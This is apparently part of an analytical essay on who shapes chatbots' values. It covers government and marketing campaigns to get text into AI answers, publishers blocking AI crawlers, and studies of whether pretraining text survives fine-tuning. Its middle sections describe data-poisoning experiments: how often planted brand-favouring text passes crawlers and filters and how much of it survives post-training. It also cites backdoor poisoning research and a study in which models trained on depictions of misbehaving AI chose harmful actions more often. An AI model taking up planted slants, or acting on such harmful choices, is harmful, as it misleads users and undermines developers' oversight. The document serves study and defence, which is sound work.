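A second Israeli campaign shows that FARA filings can expose a sponsor that a website conceals, though in this case only after the site was online and a journalist had made the connection. *Israel’s flailing chatbot army* (2026), in +972 Magazine, describes the Hanover Institute for Public Policy, a website that published 124 unsigned research papers in nine days in August 2026. Nearly all the headlines were questions that a person might type into a chatbot, such as whether Israel is committing genocide in Gaza. The site at first claimed to have no outside funding. The Guardian then used Justice Department filings to link it to Piro, a New York company working for the Israeli government through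 Havas. Thakker (2026), in *SCOOP*, reported another Israeli-funded website in September.

FARA also works only on people whom American law can reach. Clock Tower X has reason to comply because it has an office in Ohio, but the Pravda network's operators work from Russian-occupied Crimea and don't file disclosures.

### Marketing aimed at AI answers

Piro sells a similar service to other clients under the name AI Story Optimization. The service is a form of generative engine optimisation (GEO), a branch of marketing that tries to get a client's information into chatbots' answers. GEO grew out of search engine optimisation, which tries to get a website to the top of a page of search results. A shop that ranks fourth in a list of links can still win customers, but a chatbot may name only one or two shops, so the customer may never see the others.

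Advertising agencies report in Digiday, a trade publication, that most clients are concerned enough to spend more on this work. A representative of one of those agencies, Havas, argued that staying out of the field is riskier than paying to be in it. Havas sells the service, and its argument would hold whether or not the service works.

Independent evidence of the effect is thin. For a GEO campaign to work, the chatbot has to retrieve the client's page, and the page then has to change the answer. The best evidence on the second step is still the experiment on disputed territories by Li and colleagues. But the researchers supplied the state-media articles themselves, so the experiment doesn't test whether a chatbot would have found them. The failed attempts by Axios and the Washington Examiner suggest that even a well-funded client can't count on a chatbot finding its pages. A convincing study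 would follow a real campaign and compare answers about the client with answers about similar organisations that hadn't paid for one.

Clients can also lose their place overnight. Lawfare reports that the discussion site Reddit's share of ChatGPT's citations fell by 86 per cent in mid-August, to an average of 0.52 per cent. That implies a share of about 3.7 per cent before the fall:

$$\frac{0.52}{1 - 0.86} \approx 3.7$$

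An earlier drop, in September 2025, took Reddit from roughly 10 per cent to around 2 per cent and cut its share price by more than a tenth. OpenAI did not explain the change in ChatGPT's sources, but outside analysts suspected it happened because Google had limited how many search results automated tools could collect at once. Whatever the cause, a firm that pays for visibility depends on the companies that run the search tools and chatbots, and they can undo its work without telling anyone.

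This gives some support to the view that developers remain in charge, at least of retrieval.

### Industries with a stake in disputed facts

Most GEO seems to be about ordinary commercial questions, such as which hotel to book. The stakes are higher when a company's profits depend on a disputed factual question, such as whether a drug is safe, how much a fuel pollutes or whether an ingredient causes disease. An oil company or a food manufacturer could hire the same agencies as the Israeli government for the same service.

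There seems to be no well-documented case of an energy, drug or food company using paid text to change chatbots' answers about a disputed fact, but this is only weak evidence that none has tried. Reporters learned about Clock Tower X from filings required by FARA, which doesn't apply to an American company promoting its own products at home. Advertising law may prohibit false claims about those products, but it creates no public register of contracts to influence chatbots. If a drug company had signed a contract worded like Parscale's, outsiders would probably not know.

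Industry influence would also be harder to measure than a government's. Waight and colleagues could search for scripted newspaper articles because earlier research had identified the scripts. A company's view of an ingredient might appear in press releases, sponsored articles and the work of scientists it funds, with no common wording to search for. Some of that text would be accurate, since a manufacturer often knows more about its product than anyone else.

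### An experiment with brand preferences

In July 2026, Graf and colleagues published the closest thing to a test of commercial influence on training. They studied text that people add to web pages they do not own. Clock Tower X instead publishes on its own sites, but both kinds of text have to get through the same crawlers and filters.

The researchers estimated how likely such text is to end up in a training corpus. They multiplied three probabilities: that a crawled page accepts text from outsiders, that the added text is still there after a program extracts the words from the page, and that the page then passes the filters for language and quality. They measured the first on 181,857 pages from Common Crawl and the other two by adding text to saved copies of pages, so that they did not disturb any real website. The result was

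$$0.034 \times 0.719 \times 0.055 \approx 0.0013$$

or 0.13 per cent. This doesn't mean that 0.13 per cent of web pages contain propaganda. It estimates the share of crawled pages that could carry an outsider's text all the way into a corpus if somebody tried. For comparison, Wikipedia supplies 0.067 per cent of the documents in Dolma 3, the open corpus whose filters the researchers used.

The estimate could be too high, because some websites have defences against automated posting that are not visible in a saved page. Commercial developers also use their own crawlers and filters, which may be stricter or looser than those in the study. The study's filters were designed to remove junk and did little to separate planted text from genuine contributions. They passed 5.5 per cent of pages with planted text and 7.2 per cent of pages with genuine contributions, a difference the researchers do not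 consider significant.

Automatically placed adverts did not get into the training text, because the extraction tools leave out their content. The adverts of this kind that Clock Tower X pays for may therefore reach people, but they are unlikely to reach a corpus. The researchers also tested having an AI model rewrite web pages before training, which some developers do to improve their data. Rewriting removed crude attacks, such as strings of nonsense, but about two-thirds of the planted claims survived. A rewriting model is supposed to preserve a text's meaning, which includes any slanted claims.

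The researchers then trained models from scratch to see whether planted text would change them. They wrote short exchanges that favoured one company over a rival: Citroën over Renault, Boeing over Airbus, or Pfizer over Moderna. The Pfizer exchanges included invented claims about side effects and protection against new variants, so this part of the experiment comes close to testing a disputed fact about a drug. The researchers mixed a tiny amount of these exchanges into ordinary web text and trained models of five sizes, from 65 million to 1.3 billion weights.

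To measure a model's preference, they asked it new questions and compared the probability it assigned to an answer favouring one brand with the probability it assigned to the same answer with the brand names swapped. A model with no preference would favour each brand about half the time. The largest model favoured the promoted brand 52.5 per cent of the time without the planted text and 71.5 per cent with the highest dose. They then fine-tuned all the models on general chat and safety examples, which contained none of the planted text. The table gives the results for the highest dose, averaged over the three pairs of companies.

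| Weights in the model | Shift before fine-tuning (percentage points) | Shift after fine-tuning (percentage points) | Share of the effect left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 18.6 | 7.4 | 40% |
| 150 million | 20.1 | 5.6 | 28% |
| 260 million | 19.6 | 4.9 | 25% |
| 709 million | 20.7 | 0.9 | 4% |
| 1.3 billion | 19.0 | 2.6 | 14% |

After fine-tuning, under 15 per cent of the effect remained in the two larger models, although the fine-tuning was not designed to remove it. At the lower doses, the effect was smaller, and about 18 to 21 per cent of it remained in the largest model. When the planted text had no question-and-answer labels, which makes it more like ordinary prose, no measurable effect remained in the largest model.

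These results favour the developers' side of the argument about who controls a model, with some reservations. The largest model here is far smaller than those behind commercial chatbots, and five sizes are too few to assume that the decline continues. A mild preference between two car makers may also be easier to wash out than a consistent account of a war repeated across a whole country's press. (Later experiments on persistence have used other kinds of text and reached less uniform results.)

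The results also do not carry over to every kind of poisoning. Souly and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning attacks on LLMs require a near-constant number of poison samples*, tested backdoors, which make a model misbehave when it meets a hidden trigger, and found that larger models were no harder to poison than small ones. A backdoor teaches the model to respond to a trigger that appears nowhere else in its training text, whereas a campaign for Boeing has to compete with all the other training text about Boeing and Airbus.

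Graf and colleagues suggest that developers treat text from outsiders separately from a page's main content, and compare copies of the page over time to find additions. Website owners could also moderate contributions more strictly. None of these measures would catch Clock Tower X's articles, which are the main content of its own pages. But a developer could easily exclude those pages, because the company has given the Justice Department a list of its work.

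## Platforms and publishers that decide what can be crawled

Clock Tower X's client pays to get text into chatbots' answers, while many newspapers and platforms want to keep their text away from AI developers, or at least charge for it. When they refuse access, they also change the training corpus, because the remaining text makes up a larger share of it.

### Ways to turn a crawler away

The cheapest method is robots.txt. To refuse OpenAI's training crawler, a site's owner writes one line that names GPTBot and another that disallows the whole site. This is only a request. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, cite tests in which the crawlers of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Common Crawl obeyed such requests. Perplexity's crawler had a worse reputation. In June 2024 the press reported that it was ignoring robots.txt, and a month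 later 26 news sites that had given it partial access shut it out completely, according to Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao (2025), in *Is Misinformation More Open?*

Blocking a training crawler may not keep a site's text out of training data, even if the crawler complies. Of the million most visited websites, 10.6 per cent block GPTBot, but only 6.5 per cent block ChatGPT-User, the agent that fetches a page when a user asks for it. If a developer trains on its users' chats, text from a site that blocks only GPTBot could still enter the corpus through ChatGPT-User.

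A site can also refuse to send its pages to crawlers, or have the company that carries its traffic block them. Cloudflare carries about 20 per cent of web traffic, according to *Layered Data, Layered Power* (Radsch, 2026). Since July 2025 it has asked the owners of new domains whether to block AI crawlers. Blocking works against crawlers that ignore robots.txt, but it is less selective than robots.txt and may shut out a company's search engine along with its training crawler.

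Terms of service are written for lawyers, and most crawlers can't interpret them. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) audited the websites behind three open training corpora. In one corpus, C4, terms of service restricted 45 per cent of the text, while robots.txt restricted only 5 per cent. A developer whose crawler obeys every robots.txt file may therefore still collect a lot of text that the owners have forbidden it to use.

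Publishers can also sue, usually after a developer has the text. The *New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023. Radsch observes that developers tend to offer licences to large publishers, particularly those most likely to sue, so a credible threat of a lawsuit can raise the price of a licence.

### Refusals that site owners did not write

A website's robots.txt file may reflect a default set by its hosting or software company rather than a decision by the site's owner. Lawenda (2026), in *Who sets the consent signal?*, compared the files of 3.4 million Polish, Czech, Slovak, Hungarian and German websites with the templates of companies that host sites or provide their software. The share of sites refusing AI training ranged from 0.7 per cent in Germany to 3.8 per cent in the Czech Republic, where 78 per cent of the refusals came from one company's default setting.

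Shoptet runs online shops for small retailers. Archived copies of 25 of its shops show that 23 acquired a line refusing AI training between mid-August and mid-September 2026. Shop owners can change the setting, but about 60 per cent of Czech shops carry the refusal and only about 1 per cent carry a line permitting every use. Without Shoptet's default, the Czech refusal rate would be 0.84 per cent. At companies whose customers have to turn on a refusal themselves, at most 2.1 per cent do.

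Lawenda calls this "delegated consent". Garden furniture shops probably contribute little to a model's political values, but a company that hosts hundreds of local newspapers could withdraw them from future crawls in the same way, within a month and without asking any of their editors.

### Reddit, the newspapers and Wikipedia

Reddit, whose users write nearly all its text, has tried harder than most platforms to sell access. Radsch reports $60 million deals with both Google and OpenAI for a regular supply of new posts. As part of the deals, Reddit also committed to Google's cloud AI service, and OpenAI became an advertising partner. Reddit blocked other search engines too, which left Google's as the only one that could show its new discussions.

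The licence money is small beside Reddit's advertising revenue. Google pays roughly $60 million a year, or $15 million a quarter, and Reddit's sales in the second quarter of 2026 were $805 million:

$$\frac{15}{805} \approx 1.9\%$$

Investors had hoped Reddit would announce new licences with its second-quarter results, and its shares fell 21 per cent after it announced none, as The Straits Times' *Reddit stock rout on lack of AI deals* (2026) reports. Insider Monkey's *Reddit (RDDT) May Walk Away From Google’s (GOOGL) $60 Million-a-Year Deal* reports that Reddit was also considering ending its deal with Google because Google was turning Reddit's discussions into answers that people read without leaving Google.

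EconoTimes' *Reddit Revenue Rises 53% as Search Referrals Fall Further* (2026) reports that visits to Reddit from search engines fell by more than a million a week on average in October. Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, then said that Reddit would increasingly push visitors to log in. Newsroom America's *Google and Reddit Both Stumble as AI Search Eats the Web's Traffic* (2026) describes this as the end of decades of free browsing for people and bots. A login page can stop crawlers that would ignore robots.txt, but a company with a contract can still receive the posts directly.

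The *Wall Street Journal*, the *New York Post*, *The Times*, *Bild*, the *Washington Post* and *Le Monde* allow OpenAI's crawlers but block those of every other major AI developer. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti attribute this to licensing agreements. News Corp and Axel Springer own four of the six newspapers. Most publishers can't tell whether they got a good price, because the contracts are confidential. Radsch reviewed the public information and found that exclusive deals are extremely rare, so a rival developer can usually buy the same articles if it can afford them.

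Wikipedia has less to sell because its licence lets anyone copy the articles. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs it, can charge companies for a convenient feed but not for the text itself. An essay in Bot Populi complains that volunteers' work ends up in private models and that little of the resulting money returns to the encyclopedia. The complaint about money is fair, but the same licence keeps Wikipedia available to developers who could never afford Reddit or the *Wall Street Journal*, and its editors probably influence more models as a result.

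### Setting the conditions for everyone else

Radsch, of the Open Markets Institute, an American anti-monopoly campaign group, sorts training data into four kinds by who controls it.

| Kind of data | Example | Who sets the terms |
|---|---|---|
| First-party data, from a firm's own users and operations | Posts on X, Google searches | The firm, through its terms of service |
| Third-party data, under licence | Reddit posts supplied to Google | Buyer and seller, usually in confidence |
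| External data from the open web | News sites, government pages | Site owners, and intermediaries such as Cloudflare and search engines |
| Synthetic data, which AI models generate | A chatbot's answers, reused for training | Whoever runs the model, within the limits of what it learned from the other three |

Competition authorities tend to ask how much data a firm owns. Radsch argues that market power increasingly lies in setting the conditions for producing, accessing and reusing data, and that the largest firms can do this for several kinds of data at once. A firm with a popular product also collects new data each time someone uses it, which improves the product and attracts more users.

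Google is her main example. A publisher can refuse to let Google train its Gemini models on the publisher's pages through a separate robots.txt entry, Google-Extended. But Google's AI summaries draw on pages that its search crawler collects, and a publisher that refuses to appear in the summaries risks its place in the search results. Google handles more than 85 per cent of searches in many countries, so it can make refusal very damaging. This is structural power in Strange's sense, because Google sets the consequences of each option that publishers can choose.

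Other economists and lawyers doubt that data gives lasting dominance, because a developer who can't get one source can often substitute another. Radsch concedes that licensed data is unlikely to decide the competition between AI companies if the deals are not exclusive. This objection is reasonable for competition law but less reassuring about model values, because a state news agency that can teach a model grammar as well as a newspaper the developer can't get may still be a very poor source on that state's elections.

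### One archive between the sites and the developers

The web archive Common Crawl tries not to judge what it collects, but it obeys robots.txt. If a newspaper blocks its crawler, CCBot, the newspaper disappears from later releases of the archive and from every corpus built from them. Filtered versions of Common Crawl supplied over 80 per cent of the training text for GPT-3 and for Meta's first Llama model. In August and September 2025, 9.5 per cent of the top million sites blocked CCBot.

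So an owner who wants to stop OpenAI from using an archive of articles has to shut out universities and small developers as well. Researchers who use Common Crawl to study which sites refuse AI training will also miss many refusals. Lawenda drew 10,000 domains at random from Slovakia's national register and found that 4.3 per cent of the reachable sites refused AI training. Among those that Common Crawl had recorded, 2.9 per cent did.

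### Which news sites have closed

Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues compared news sites that the rating organisation Media Bias/Fact Check rates as highly factual with sites it rates as unreliable. They checked each site's robots.txt file for 63 AI crawlers and similar agents. They also requested each home page while posing as two of Anthropic's crawlers, to see whether the server would refuse.

| | Reputable news sites | Misinformation sites |
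|---|---|---|
| Sites in the study | 3,369 | 710 |
| Sites with a valid robots.txt file | 3,179 | 493 |
| Of those, share refusing at least one AI crawler | 60.0% | 9.1% |
| Average number of AI crawlers named | 15.5 | 0.77 |
| Share whose file refused Common Crawl in May 2025 | 48.3% | 3.1% |
| Share whose server turned away ClaudeBot | 24.8% | 25.6% |

The share of reputable sites refusing at least one crawler rose from 23 per cent in September 2023 to nearly 60 per cent in May 2025. Among misinformation sites it rose from 4.6 to 9.2 per cent. Popularity explains some of the gap, since popular sites of both kinds refuse crawlers more often, but 10 of the 14 most popular misinformation sites that the researchers could reach set no limits on AI crawlers in robots.txt.

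The last row of the table shows that misinformation sites turned away ClaudeBot as often as reputable sites did, though almost none of the misinformation sites mentioned it in robots.txt. Perhaps their hosting companies block it for them, as Shoptet refuses AI training for its shops. More reputable sites (18.0 per cent) than misinformation sites (10.2 per cent) turned away Anthropic's other crawler. The study did not test whether servers refuse CCBot, so misinformation sites may be somewhat less open than their robots.txt files suggest.

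Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found the same pattern in a sample of 3,668 news outlets, which overlaps with this one because both use the same ratings. Among outlets with high factual standards, 55.4 per cent disallowed GPTBot, compared with 3.7 per cent of those with low standards. The share was 58.0 per cent among politically neutral outlets, 19.6 per cent among left-leaning ones and 4.1 per cent among right-leaning ones.

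Data from September 2022, before ChatGPT, cover a broader set of websites that Twitter users had shared. Among these, sites with politically mixed audiences and sites with one-sided audiences refused CCBot about equally often, at 2.6 and 3.0 per cent. By 2025, 18.5 per cent of the mixed sites refused GPTBot, against about 7 per cent of the one-sided ones. The political gap seems to have opened only after publishers began reacting to AI.

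### Do state media gain from this?

Li and colleagues had already found that state-controlled outlets made up a growing share of state-media pages in English crawls as independent public broadcasters withdrew. The comparison of reputable and misinformation sites supports part of that account by showing that reputable publishers are withdrawing, but it did not cover state media as a group.

A hypothetical example gives an idea of how large the effect could be. Suppose that reputable newspapers wrote 60 of the 100 pages about an election and state outlets wrote 40. If the newspapers refuse Common Crawl at the rate in the table, and the state outlets refuse it as rarely as misinformation sites do, the state outlets' share becomes

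$$\frac{40 \times (1 - 0.031)}{40 \times (1 - 0.031) + 60 \times (1 - 0.483)} \approx 0.56$$

It rises from 40 to 56 per cent, although the state outlets have published nothing new.

In a real corpus, the change could be smaller, because other sites copy and summarise newspaper articles, and those copies stay available. Developers can also keep using old crawls. In FineWeb-Edu, a part of FineWeb selected for educational quality, over 20 per cent of the text collected before 2024 came from pages that now block Common Crawl. The refusals therefore matter most for recent events. A model can still learn about Russia's seizure of Crimea from 2014 newspaper articles, but its training data may contain much less independent reporting on an election held last month.

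Bouchaud and Ramaciotti looked for the effect in FineWeb itself. Between the first release of 2020 and one from 2025, the share of text from highly factual news sources fell from 0.46 to 0.26 per cent. The share from highly partisan sites rose, though the paper gives several figures for the increase, the smallest of which is from 27.7 to 31.0 per cent. They do not claim that crawler rules caused either change, and comparing two releases can't separate the effect of the refusals from that of other changes to the web over those five years.

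It is thus plausible that freely available state media gain as independent media withdraw. Researchers have partly measured this, Li and colleagues most directly. Nobody has yet trained one model with the withdrawn journalism and another without it to test whether the shift changes a model's stance.

### Developers who can pay and developers who can't

*Apertus* (2025) describes an open model whose developers respected websites' refusals by removing the text of any site that had blocked at least one of a list of AI crawlers. They applied this to old crawls too, so if a newspaper started blocking one of these crawlers in 2024, they also removed its articles from 2015. The loss of text was larger in English than in other languages.

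OpenAI can buy some of the missing journalism. An open developer usually can't, partly because of the price and partly because publishing its corpus for inspection would mean giving the licensed articles away to everyone. Radsch warns of a two-tier system in which the companies that scraped the most text before anyone objected can now afford to present themselves as responsible buyers. This matters for political influence because the developers that respect refusals and open their data to scrutiny may end up relying most heavily on whatever publishers, including state media, give away.

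The usual measures of quality would not alert developers to one-sided coverage in their training data. *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (2025) compared 1.5-billion-parameter models trained with and without text from sites that had opted out of crawling. The difference in general knowledge was close to zero, though models trained without major publishers did worse in specialised fields such as biomedicine. The proportion of FineWeb that counts as highly educational has grown from 8.3 per cent on average before 2022 to 9.7 per cent since. These results would give a developer little reason to pay for newspapers. But a corpus could score well on both knowledge and educational quality while covering an election mostly from one side.

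### Ranking and moderation before the crawl

A platform's rules affect what people write there before a crawler reaches it. Moderators delete some posts, and users don't write others because they expect them to be deleted. A ranking program then determines which of the remaining posts most people see. The popular ones attract replies, quotations and imitations, all of which a crawler may collect as separate text.

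OpenAI once used such a ranking directly. Bot Populi lists a corpus called WebText among the sources of GPT-3. OpenAI built the original version from web pages linked in Reddit posts with a net score of at least three. Reddit users who voted for links they found interesting were therefore helping to choose training data without knowing it.

Cohen (2026) argues in *Public Utility for What?* that this kind of influence goes well beyond individual posts. Large platforms have designed their systems to produce whatever keeps people engaged, and a model trained on that content learns its styles of communication. Much of the freely available text is promotional, and a growing share comes from AI models. If platforms had built their systems for another purpose, "all the data" on the web would look different. Cohen concludes that AI governance, which concentrates on models and their uses, neglects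 the systems that produced the data.

Cohen's argument explains something that a study of crawler rules can't, because robots.txt doesn't record posts that were never written. But Cohen supports it mainly with examples of strange or hateful output, some of which a developer's later choices could have produced. A better test would compare models trained on the same discussions under two different rankings. Moderation also improves a corpus, since without it much of the text would be spam.

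### When one owner has every stage

Elon Musk controls the platform X (formerly Twitter), the online encyclopedia Grokipedia and the AI model Grok. X supplies its users' posts to xAI, which trains Grok on them. xAI launched Grokipedia in October 2025, with articles that Grok writes or adapts from Wikipedia. In Radsch's terms, the posts are first-party data and the articles Grok writes are synthetic data. X restricts other companies from using its posts for AI training, so it can reserve them for Grok or sell access to them.

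This arrangement could form a feedback loop. X's ranking affects what people post, Grok learns from the posts, Grokipedia records Grok's account of a subject, and the next version of Grok may train on that account. Outsiders can't tell how much of Grok's training text comes from X or Grokipedia, so they don't know how much the loop affects Grok.

Because xAI builds Grok, anything Musk's companies do to the model through X is a developer preparing its own training text, not upstream influence. An owner who wants different answers also has quicker methods than reshaping a social network, as xAI showed when it steered Grok towards one political topic.

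The word "upstream" is still useful for describing xAI's influence on other companies' models. If Common Crawl saves a Grokipedia article and another company trains on it, xAI has influenced a model that it neither builds nor deploys, even if it also uses the article to train its own. X's users are also still outsiders, so a government that runs thousands of accounts there could influence Grok without owning the platform or the model.

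Common ownership of X and xAI makes it easier to assign responsibility for Grok. A regulator has a single group to question, and xAI can hardly claim that it had no way of knowing how X ranks posts. Common ownership also weakens protection against slanted data. Defenders of developer-centred rules assume that a developer can filter out a slanted source, but a developer has much less reason to do so when its owner also owns the source.

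### Bargaining over price, and power over the agenda

Reddit and most newspapers would, at least in principle, supply the missing text if they were paid, so their refusals are ordinary bargaining. They withhold whole sites, football reports included, and do not choose which political subjects a model will learn about. If state media gain as a result, that is closer to what Dowding calls systematic luck than to power, unless the government helped push the newspapers behind their paywalls.

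Google's treatment of publishers is also a form of bargaining, though Google largely sets the terms. Shoptet's default setting determines whether thousands of shops can be crawled before any bargaining starts. Both are examples of structural power, but not of agenda-setting in Bachrach and Baratz's sense, because neither keeps a particular issue from being raised.

Platforms can suppress a subject through moderation and ranking. If a platform's managers made posts about a massacre hard to find, users would write fewer of them, and developers could not license posts that were never written. This would count as suppression only if the managers selected by subject. A ranking program that favours lively arguments over dull ones changes how much attention a subject gets, which is the weaker, journalistic kind of agenda-setting that McCombs and Shaw measured. xAI has a more direct form of this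 power over Grokipedia, where it can decide which subjects have an article and what each article leaves out.

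## How much of the source text's influence survives a developer's later training

Governments, marketers and platforms can change what a training corpus contains, but the developer does the final training. If post-training erased whatever a model had picked up from outside text, it would hardly matter who wrote that text, and developers would indeed govern the model's values.

Some researchers keep the post-training the same and change the text a model is trained on before it. They usually find that part of the text's effect remains after post-training. Others start from one base model and change the post-training, and they find that the model's answers can change a great deal. Both findings can be true because an answer can depend on both stages. Few experiments vary both, so it is hard to say which matters more.

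### Left-leaning text and left-leaning answers

Most studies of chatbots' politics find that the chatbots lean left. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, looked for the same lean in training data. They chose three families of open models, OLMo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia, whose training sets do not overlap. They sampled English documents from each set, leaving out code and mathematics, and used AI models to label each one left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. More than 90 per cent were neutral, mostly because they had nothing to do with politics. The last column of the table gives the correlation between the political stances in a training set and those of the model trained on it.

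| Training set | Use | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Ratio | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | Pretraining, OLMo 3 | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 | 0.92 |
| Dolmino 3 | Last part of pretraining, OLMo 3 | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 | 0.91 |
| RefinedWeb | Pretraining, Falcon 2 | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 | 0.88 |
| The Pile | Pretraining, Pythia | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 | 0.66 |
| Fine-tuning examples | Post-training, OLMo 3 | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.29 | 0.96 |
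| Preference pairs | Post-training, OLMo 3 | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.47 | 0.93 |

Left-leaning documents outnumber right-leaning ones in every dataset, by between 1.66 and 6.29 to 1. The true imbalance may be larger, because the labelling method missed more left-leaning documents than right-leaning ones when the researchers checked it against human judgements. The two most lopsided datasets are those OLMo 3's developers assembled for post-training. The politics of the web therefore can't fully explain why a chatbot leans left, although only about 2.5 per cent of the post-training text is political, compared with 5.4 per cent of the pretraining text.

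To measure the models' stances, the researchers used 239 statements from European voting-advice websites, such as a proposal for free childcare at least three days a week. They put each statement to a model in 72 versions and collected 30 answers to every version. From these they calculated a score between −1 (always opposed) and 1 (always in favour) on eight policy issues, including migration, welfare and the environment. They scored the training documents in a similar way:

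$$S = \frac{s - o}{s + o}$$

Here $s$ is the number of documents that support a policy and $o$ the number that oppose it. If 75 documents support more welfare spending and 25 oppose it, $S$ is 0.5.

The average correlation between models and their data is high, at 0.88, but each correlation rests on eight points, one for each issue. Falcon 2's correlation is also 0.88, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.46 to 0.98. Pythia's interval includes zero, partly because the model gave so many invalid answers. Five of the seven pairings behind the average come from OLMo 3 at different stages of training, so the average reflects that family more than language models in general.

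Correlation is also unaffected by scale. If every stance in a model were twice as strong as in its data, the correlation would still be perfect. The result therefore suggests that models favour roughly the same policies as their training text, but it doesn't show how much of that preference comes from the text.

The pretraining sets also resemble one another closely, with an average correlation of 0.96. Suppose a model's stances correlate at 0.88 with its own corpus, which correlates at 0.96 with a second corpus that the model has never seen. The model's correlation with the second corpus must then lie in the range

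$$0.96 \times 0.88 \pm \sqrt{(1 - 0.96^2)(1 - 0.88^2)} \approx 0.71 \text{ to } 0.98$$

So the model would seem to have learned its political views from text that was not in its training data. Ceron and colleagues acknowledge that their correlations do not establish a cause.

Their study is also a poor test of whether post-training can override the source text. OLMo 3's post-training examples lean the same way as its pretraining text, so nothing pushed its stances in the other direction. The stances keep the same direction from the base model to the finished one, but this doesn't show that the source text's influence would survive post-training that opposed it.

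### How fast fine-tuning changes a stance, and who wrote the examples

Bhatia and colleagues pushed models in different directions with two sets of fine-tuning examples. They used four base models with 3 to 8 billion weights, from Meta's Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 families. At intervals during training, they asked each model 550 questions on 11 topics and had GPT-4o judge its stances.

They call a change in the probability of a stance a value drift and measure it in two ways. Drift magnitude is the probability $v$ of a stance $s$ at the end of a training stage minus its probability at the start. Drift time is the fraction of the stage that passes before the probability comes within the margin of error of its highest or lowest point:

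$$M_s = v_s(\text{end}) - v_s(\text{start}), \qquad \eta_s = \frac{\text{steps needed}}{\text{total steps}}$$

The rise of 0.38 in the smallest Llama model's neutral answers about immigration is a drift magnitude. Its drift time was 0.09, which means that in a run of 10,000 steps, the model would have come close to its peak after 900 steps.

That result came from fine-tuning on WildChat, a collection of users' conversations with ChatGPT. About 72 per cent of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral. In Alpaca, the other set, 67 per cent supported the position, and models trained on it became more supportive. Both sets are used to teach models to follow instructions, and their makers weren't trying to teach opinions about immigration.

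Bhatia and colleagues think WildChat is so neutral because its answers come from GPT-3.5, which tended to avoid taking sides. If so, OpenAI's choices for its own product changed the stances of Llama and Qwen models that OpenAI neither built nor deployed. This upstream influence entered through fine-tuning, the stage of training that developers are supposed to control most closely. Developers choose the examples but may not write them or know what stances they contain.

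A government's influence could spread in the same way. Waight and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 described China more favourably in Chinese than in English, so a model fine-tuned on Chinese conversations with it might pick up some of that slant. Bhatia and colleagues used only the English part of WildChat, so they did not test this.

Next they trained the models on two popular sets of human preferences, in which each prompt has a preferred and a rejected answer. They describe the resulting drift as minimal. That description is fair for abortion, where no probability moved by more than 0.13 in the runs they tabulate, but less fair for climate change, where one training method raised support by 0.27. The preferred and rejected answers in these sets mostly differ in style, such as length or tone, so they provide little signal for changing a model's position.

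To see what preference training could do with clearer instructions, the researchers made 9,453 pairs in which one answer supported a position and the other opposed it. The outcome then depended on the method. With direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the model on the pairs themselves, rewarding supportive answers about immigration raised the probability of support by 0.53. Rewarding opposition moved the same model only part of the way, because fine-tuning had already made it lean towards support. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) changed almost nothing. That method maximises

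$$\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

where $r$ is a score for how well people would like answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the model $\pi$ has moved from the fine-tuned version $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. The developer sets $\beta$, the penalty for moving. A lower penalty allowed more drift.

A developer can therefore still change a stance this late in training if it has noticed the stance and collected examples that contradict it. Standard preference data probably won't change the stance the model learned in fine-tuning.

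Something similar seems to hold in much larger commercial models, at least for safety. In *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* (2026), researchers at Google DeepMind gave the base versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash only supervised fine-tuning. These models behaved much like the released versions on tests of harmful choices, cheating and excessive refusals. The researchers had expected reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training favours the attempts that score well, to contribute more. They credit pretraining and fine-tuning together, so their comparison doesn't show how much each contributed.

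### Models that read different accounts of AI

In their experiment on writing about AI, Tice and colleagues trained four models, each with 6.9 billion weights, on about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The first model learned from ordinary web text, and the second from text with most discussion of AI removed. The other two learned from ordinary text plus about 1 per cent of machine-written documents, which showed AI systems behaving badly for one model and well for the other.

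The test had 4,174 questions, each with a safe and a harmful action. The added documents described situations like those in 2,671 of them. The other 1,503 had no matching documents, so they show whether the effect carries over to new situations.

| Training text | Harmful choices, situations like those in the added documents | Harmful choices, other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
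| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Bad examples added | 51% | 40% |
| Good examples added | 9% | 6% |

Good examples had a large effect in both kinds of situation, while bad examples had a small effect, and only in situations that resembled the documents.

All four models then received identical post-training, with about 2 million example conversations and 270,000 preference pairs. With an added instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on ordinary text made harmful choices 34 per cent of the time, and the model with good examples 9 per cent. A rough estimate of how much of the original difference survived is

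$$\frac{34 - 9}{45 - 9} \approx 0.69$$

or about 70 per cent. It is rough because the instructions before and after post-training were not the same.

After post-training, the model trained on examples of badly behaved AI systems made fewer harmful choices than the model trained on ordinary text, though still more than the one trained on good examples. Exposure to the bad examples seems to have made it easier to correct. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model that has seen plenty of bad conduct early on may recognise it better, which gives post-training a clearer target. Chance might also have contributed, since they trained only one model of each kind. However, bad examples introduced late in pretraining could cause a lasting increase in harmful choices.

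These results support both sides of the argument about who governs a model's values. Removing discussion of AI cut harmful choices from 45 to 31 per cent, so in Dahl's terms the public's writing about AI had a power of 0.14 over the base model's conduct. But it would be odd to say that the novelists, journalists and safety researchers who wrote that text governed anything, because they had no common plan and some of them were trying to prevent the behaviour that their writing made more likely.

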